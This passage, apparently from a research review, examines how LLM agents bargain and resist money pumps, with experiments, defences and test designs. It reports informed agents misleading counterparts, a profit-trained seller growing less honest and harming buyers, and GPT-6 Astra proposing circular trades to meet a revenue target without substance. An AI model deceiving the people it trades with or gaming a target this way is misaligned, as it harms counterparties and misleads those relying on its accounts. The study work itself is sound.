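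In each of up to six rounds, both agents made an offer and sent a message. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations, one agent knew both agents' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range of its opponent's. Game theory predicts that the informed agent should get most of the surplus. The table shows the share that went to the uninformed agent when the same model played both sides.

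| Model | Uninformed buyer | Uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The uninformed agent came out ahead in every case. When both agents knew both limits, they split the surplus almost evenly, so an agent gained from knowing less.

The informed agents tried to mislead. A separate model, GPT-5.2, rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even at their own expense), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. Their averages were between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were slightly trusting on average but got the better deals.

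Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the informed agents conceded too much towards the uninformed agents' opening offers. Unlike a claim about costs, an opening offer doesn't assert anything that an agent could doubt. If they are right, this is the same weakness that Cosentino and colleagues found, and the losses came from poor bargaining by agents that were trying to deceive.

### A seller trained to earn more

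The result changed when the researchers trained a seller to maximise its share of the surplus. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning turned off, and left the buyer untrained. The average price rose by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method. The trained seller's honesty rating fell by as much as 0.72 points.

With the more effective method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, which was the price at which it could have bought the same goods on the open market. On average, the buyer would have been better off not trading. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call this their cleanest demonstration of direct monetary harm to the other party.

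The seller caused the harm, but the buyer also failed at its task. It had its own limit available and could pay more only by agreeing to a higher price. A line of code comparing each offer with the limit would have prevented the loss, whatever the seller said. The losses also didn't depend on clever persuasion. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, its messages stayed bland while its offers moved past the other side's limit. The pair also closed fewer deals, which lowered their combined gains by up to 14 percent of the surplus.

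This buyer was a much weaker model than the ones companies now use as shopping agents. The experiment shows that ordinary training for profit can produce a seller that harms a weak buyer, but a current frontier model as the buyer might have kept to its limit.

### Markets and shops

Stronger agents also captured more value in Anthropic's Project Deal, the week of trading between employees' agents. The weaker agents lost value by making poor bargains. An agent with a consistent ranking knows whether it would rather have a snowboard or 80 dollars, but the ranking doesn't help it work out whether the seller would accept 60.

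In Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold some goods for less than it had paid for them. These sales were also poor bargains, and they went against the model's task, which was to make a profit.

An agent can also earn less than it should when nobody is working against it. All the models in *LemonadeBench* (2026), a simulated business, made a profit, and the best reached 70 percent of the theoretical maximum. Some managed stock badly, and others sold plenty but charged too little. If a company put the same agents in a market with a hostile trader, it would have to subtract the profit lost to these mistakes before attributing the remaining shortfall to the trader.

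Some circular trades look like money pumps but aren't. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation of a coffee market, two agents ran competing roasting companies, each with a revenue target of 20,000 dollars. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that each company buy 30 kilos of roasted coffee from the other at 1,000 dollars a kilo, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Each company would have recorded 30,000 dollars in revenue and still had 30 kilos of coffee. Neither would have had to pay for 90 days, and the simulation lasted only 30.

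Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but declined, because the revenue would have had no economic substance. When GPT-6 Astra ran both companies, it made the trades. Two GPT-6 Astra agents also made such trades when their target was net income and the accounting rules did not require them to revalue their stock at the end of the period.

The goods move in a circle, as in a money pump, but neither agent pays the other. Each agent meets its target without doing what the target was meant to encourage, so both fail to follow the task, and anyone who relies on the accounts is deceived. A researcher who counted every circular trade in the trading records as a money pump would misclassify this one.

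### People who lost money and learned

In 1990 the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported experiments in which they traded against people with preference reversals, who soon stopped reversing. This was a true money pump, because the subjects' choices contradicted the prices they had set themselves.

A consistency test given before the trading would have identified these people as easy to exploit, but that would have been true only for the first few trades. A low score can therefore overstate how much someone will lose in a long series of offers, since losing money is a good reason to become more careful. Cherry and colleagues found that the lesson can even carry over to another market.

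A language model agent that starts a new conversation for each offer has no record of its earlier losses to learn from, so a trader can repeat a pump that worked before.

Even an agent that learns can learn too narrow a lesson. It might notice after two rounds that one trader keeps profiting and stop dealing with that trader. But several traders could each make one offer, perhaps months apart, and share the proceeds. To catch this, the agent would have to track its own holdings as well as which traders it distrusts.

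### Defences that don't require consistent preferences

Developers can limit an agent's losses without repairing its preferences. The simplest defence is a price limit that the software enforces, which would have stopped the buyer that paid more than the market price. A limit set at the price of the same goods elsewhere blocks few good purchases. But if the user guessed a limit of 150 dollars, the agent will miss an excellent board at 155. A price limit also does not stop a pump in which every trade is within the limit.

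To stop those, the software can keep a record of everything the agent has held and refuse any trade that would leave it with less of something, and no more of anything else, than it had at some earlier point. Money counts as one of the goods, and the software should leave out goods that the user has already taken or used. This rule prevents the agent from buying back its own snowboard at a loss and blocks the earlier pump with coffee and tea. The software can apply the rule without knowing what the agent prefers or who is making the offer.

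But the rule will sometimes block a good trade. Suppose the agent sells its user's skis for 100 dollars in May. In November, the user decides to go skiing and would pay 250 dollars for them, and the buyer would sell them back for 130. Buying them back would leave the user with the same skis and 30 dollars less than in May, so the agent refuses, and the user misses a gain of 120 dollars. The developer could allow exceptions when circumstances have changed, but a trader could then invent a change in circumstances.

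The developer must also decide which goods count as the same. If every snowboard counts as a different good, a trader can take the agent's board and later sell the agent another of the same model. If all used snowboards count as the same, the agent can never pay a little extra for a better one. A broader definition stops more pumps but also blocks more good trades.

A cap on the number of swaps gives a firmer guarantee. The agent that accepted a tenth of 200 losing swaps, each costing 1 percent of its stake, lost 20 percent on average. With a cap of five swaps, it can't lose more than 5 percent. If honest traders also offer it 20 swaps, each worth 2 dollars to its user after the fee, it could gain 40 dollars from them without the cap but at most 10 with it. If it uses up its five swaps on bad offers, it gains nothing.

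Agents can also walk away. This defeats the pump in which a seller charges a dollar to stop making offers, because an agent that can end the conversation for free has no reason to pay. An agent loses little by leaving when it already has what its user wanted. If it was sent to buy one snowboard, it can stop once it has bought a suitable one, and it will miss only the chance of a better board later.

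The agent loses more by leaving before it has made a deal. In the grocery experiment, the buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so every failed negotiation wasted the whole surplus. In the car experiment, where neither side knew the other's preferences, a typical deal was worth 0.65 to the buyer and 0.45 to the seller, compared with 0 for walking away. An agent that left whenever it suspected a poor bargain would often have ended up with nothing instead of a mediocre deal.

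## How to test whether the score predicts losses

To test whether the score predicts losses, a researcher would have to give the same models budget tasks and then a series of offers to trade the same goods. The researcher would also have to check that each model was actually trading, because a model that refuses every offer loses nothing and would rank as the safest trader if the study counted only losses. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

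### Budget tasks first, then offers

Suppose the goods are coffee and tea. Each model completes 40 sets of 25 budget rounds, with a fresh context for every set. The researcher draws the prices at random and checks that random choosers would nearly always violate GARP. The researcher also varies the wording and units so that a model can't earn a perfect score by splitting its points in proportion to the numbers.

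Twenty of the sets provide the efficiency score. The other twenty provide an estimate of the model's tastes, such as the CES function that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5. If the same answers provided both, a few careless ones would lower the score and distort the estimated tastes, which could make the model's later trades look worse than they were. The score and the losses would then be correlated even if the score didn't predict the losses.

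For the second part, the model starts a new context with 50 bags of coffee and 50 of tea, and a trader proposes up to 60 swaps, one at a time. The model sees what it holds and what it has already swapped. It can only accept or refuse each swap, so its bargaining skill doesn't affect the result. The trader takes its profit in coffee and tea because the budget rounds don't show how the model values leftover money.

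The trader can build some offers from the model's budget answers. In the earlier example, an agent with a budget of 100 bought (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (40, 20) at prices (2, 1). Suppose this agent now holds (48, 24). That bundle would have cost 96 at the first prices, so the agent's first purchase revealed a preference for (20, 40) over it, and the agent should accept (20, 40) in exchange. At the second prices, (20, 40) would have cost 80, so the agent should then swap it for (40, 20). After both swaps, the agent has lost a sixth of its coffee and a sixth of its tea.

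Answers that satisfy GARP never yield this kind of pump, so the study also needs a trader that makes random offers and one that learns from which offers the model accepts.

### Measuring the loss

Let U be the fitted utility function, written so that doubling both goods doubles U. The exploitation loss is then:

[U(consistent agent's final holdings) − U(model's final holdings)] / U(starting holdings)

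The consistent agent is a short program that accepts a swap only if it raises U. It needs its own session with the same trader, because the offers made to the model would often require goods the program doesn't hold. If the fitted weight and curvature are both 0.5, the starting bundle has a U of 50, and the program keeps that U if it refuses every swap. If the model ends with 36 bags of coffee and 49 of tea, its U is 42.25, a loss of 15.5 percent relative to the program.

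The fitted function could be wrong, and a perfectly consistent model might like tea more than the function implies. So the researcher should also count the sessions in which a model ends with less of both goods, as it does here, because that is a loss whichever good the model prefers.

Some of the loss may come from random mistakes. To estimate how much, the researcher can repeat single offers in fresh contexts, record how often the model chooses against its fitted preferences, and add errors at the same rate to the program. If the error-prone program loses 8 percent and the model loses 12 percent, random mistakes don't explain the remaining 4 percentage points, which may come from a cycle or drift.

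An honest trader should run some sessions to identify models that refuse to trade. It should offer swaps that clearly raise U and word them like all the others. If a model turns these down too, its lack of losses against the other traders is no evidence of good preferences.

A model might also lose nothing because the trader is incompetent. The researcher can check this by testing the trader on a simulated agent with a known weakness, such as the earlier one that lost 16 percent of its goods per round trip because its taste for coffee and tea drifted. If the trader can't find this pump, its failure against a model that scores 0.998 is weak evidence that the model resists money pumps. Tests on simulated agents with smaller and smaller flaws would show which flaws the trader can detect, and an agent with fixed tastes should lose nothing.

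### Scores that barely differ

If most models in the study satisfy GARP as often as GPT-3.5 did with the standard wording, nearly all of them will score 1, and any correlation between score and losses will depend on the few that score lower.

Even when scores differ, the differences may not reappear on a retest. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between subjects instead of measurement error (Krajcsi, 2026, *Reliability and statistical power*). Suppose error has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the subjects' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the reliability is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0001), or 0.8. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, the reliability falls to 0.2, even though the test is just as precise.

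This seems to be what happens with people. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) analysed eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants and found reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.63 for the efficiency score. Letting people revise some of their choices didn't improve reliability, which suggests that careless mistakes weren't keeping it low. Most people were simply very consistent. The group average predicted someone's next score about twice as well as their own previous score did.

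The formula for the score may add to the problem. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* reports a correlation of −0.033 between two measurements of the efficiency score in the same people, and says this was not due to a lack of differences between people. It notes that the score depends only on the worst violation, so a single odd choice can change it. The Houtman-Maks index, which is based on the largest set of choices that satisfies GARP, had a higher correlation of 0.303. But Nitsch and colleagues found no consistent advantage for that index, so changing the formula is unlikely to be enough.

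A researcher testing models can average many sets to make the measurement error very small. That would separate a model with a true score of 0.998 from one with 0.999, but a trader might never notice the difference. The study also needs harder tasks, on which models differ more. The Dutch-book test shows that this is possible. When Andrews and Sarkar compared the guaranteed profits against their 15 models, they could tell the two models apart in 101 of the 105 possible pairs, compared with only 32 when they used a measure of forecast accuracy.

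### How many models the study needs

As Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out, the reliabilities of two measures limit the correlation that anyone can observe between them. On average, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Suppose the efficiency score has a true correlation of 0.6 with low losses, and the reliabilities are 0.3 for the score and 0.7 for the losses. The expected observed correlation is

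0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.27

A study needs about 100 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation this small at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the score's reliability were also 0.7, about 42 models would be enough.

Researchers can invert the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* gives an example from psychology in which the measures had reliabilities of 0.46 to 0.66, and the correction raised a correlation of about 0.3 to about 0.5. But the correction also magnifies the uncertainty. With 100 models and an observed correlation of 0.27, the 95 percent interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.18 to 0.98, even if the researcher knew both reliabilities exactly.

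A hundred models are also not independent, because many are versions of one another or learned from similar text. If they came from 20 families of five, and the correlation between models in the same family were 0.7 on each measure, the study would be about as informative as one with 34 unrelated models.

General ability alone could make the score correlate with low losses. If the score and low losses each correlate at 0.7 with ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other. This is a serious possibility, because the 15 forecasters' coherence closely tracked their accuracy. If ability explains the correlation, a company could get the same information from an ordinary benchmark. The study should therefore measure ability separately and test whether the score still helps predict losses once ability is accounted for.

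Researchers could vary consistency within each model, for example by fine-tuning copies to be more or less consistent. If the less consistent copies lose more, differences in ability between models can't explain the result. The researchers would still need to check that fine-tuning hadn't made those copies less capable in general.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model gets through 300 sessions without a loss. If its true loss rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on its loss rate is therefore about 1 percent. A company that ran 10,000 such sessions a day could still see up to 100 losses a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 sessions without a loss.

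This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent. If the trader repeats one script and the model runs at temperature 0, 300 sessions provide little more evidence than one. The bound also applies only to the traders in the study, and nobody can test every possible trader. A trader can form 4,600 different three-step loops from 25 budget rounds, and about 1.2 trillion ten-step loops. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* found that ignoring loops of more than four steps barely changed the average index in the supermarket data, so short loops are a sensible place to start.

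A more modest goal is to show that a model resists a specified class of traders. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) does this for beliefs. Under its definition, a model passes at level (k, ε) if no trader who bets on at most k related statements can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. At k = 2, a trader can exploit a model whose probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. At k = 3, the trader can also combine claims such as "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C". A computer can check any fixed k reasonably fast, but no known method checks full coherence quickly in every case.

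For coffee and tea, the class could be all traders who make at most 60 take-it-or-leave-it swaps and send no messages, and ε could be 1 percent of the starting goods. A result for that class would not cover a trader who sends the model flattering messages or returns the next day.

The choice of class can change the result. Dragonevskiy tested four small models and found that the median guaranteed profit was close to zero when the trader kept to one question format. But a trader who could ask the same question in Russian and in English made an average of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest.

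The paper argues that training on text can cause this. Suppose half the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, but those who assert it write 60 percent of the formal text and 40 percent of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one. A trader can buy a ticket on the claim from the model at 0.4 and sell it back at 0.6.

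### Training a model against a trader

Dragonevskiy then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions while penalising it for the profit that the best trader at k = 2 could make. On statements not seen in training, the median profit from negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for copies trained on the questions alone. But two of the four trained copies became coherent by giving answers that did not track the truth. Training can produce a model that assigns 50 percent to every statement, or one whose confident answers agree with one another but not with the facts. The trading equivalent would be a model that learns to refuse every swap.

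Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities largely fixed this. Eight of ten new copies met the paper's stability standard, and on average the ten were about as accurate as copies trained without the trader. The accuracy penalty alone did nothing to stop the trader that switched between formats, so the copies' resistance to that trader came from training against it.

In another experiment, the trader was a small network that had to learn which bets were worth making. Half of the bets were decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75 percent of its stakes on the genuine bets, up from about 50 percent. The coffee-and-tea trader would need this kind of check too.

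The training carried over only partly to new wording. In a second model family, the median profit on an unfamiliar form of negation was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for copies without the training and almost exactly zero on the familiar form. One of four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, although other settings later seemed to prevent this. All these experiments concern beliefs in small models, and nobody seems to have trained a model against a trader in goods.

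### When the score becomes a target

Andrews proposes a training penalty of 1 minus the efficiency score. This penalty suits training because it changes smoothly as a model's choices change. The money pump index, which he considers as an alternative, can jump when a choice changes slightly.

*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) lists three drawbacks of using the score as a training penalty: the penalty may affect training in unexpected ways, someone has to decide how much weight it gets, and the score is unreliable. The unreliability seems less serious than it first appears. It makes it hard to rank subjects who are all very consistent, but a training penalty only needs to detect contradictions in one model's answers. A bigger problem is that the penalty has almost nothing to correct in a model that already scores 1 on nearly every set.

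Their own method uses GARP to create training data. They generated 50,000 artificial consumers by drawing random purchases and rejecting any that would violate GARP, then fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model, on the results. They tested it on 154 people who had each made 50 choices among three goods. Its prediction error was 31 percent lower than the original model's for the next choice and 17 to 18 percent lower over longer periods, although only 20 of the people satisfied GARP. This shows that a model can learn how people respond to prices from consistent data. It is not evidence that the model itself would choose consistently, because Chronos-2 only predicts other people's purchases.

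Training on the score also makes it weaker evidence, because a model may learn a shortcut, such as always splitting the points equally, before it learns anything useful for trade. Andrews recommends varying the settings and wordings, which would help prevent this. He adds that a second model could invent new problems based on the first model's failures. Few shortcuts would work on such varied problems, but the problems would still be one-shot choices, so a model could pass them and still be careless about a series of swaps.

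The developer should therefore keep the trading sessions out of training and use them only as a test. One experiment would train ten copies of a model with the penalty and ten on the same problems without it, then test all twenty against the same traders. If the copies trained with the penalty scored higher on new budget tasks but lost just as much to the traders, the penalty would have improved the score without making the model safer. With ten copies in each group, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in losses of about 1.3 standard deviations, so it could miss a smaller benefit.
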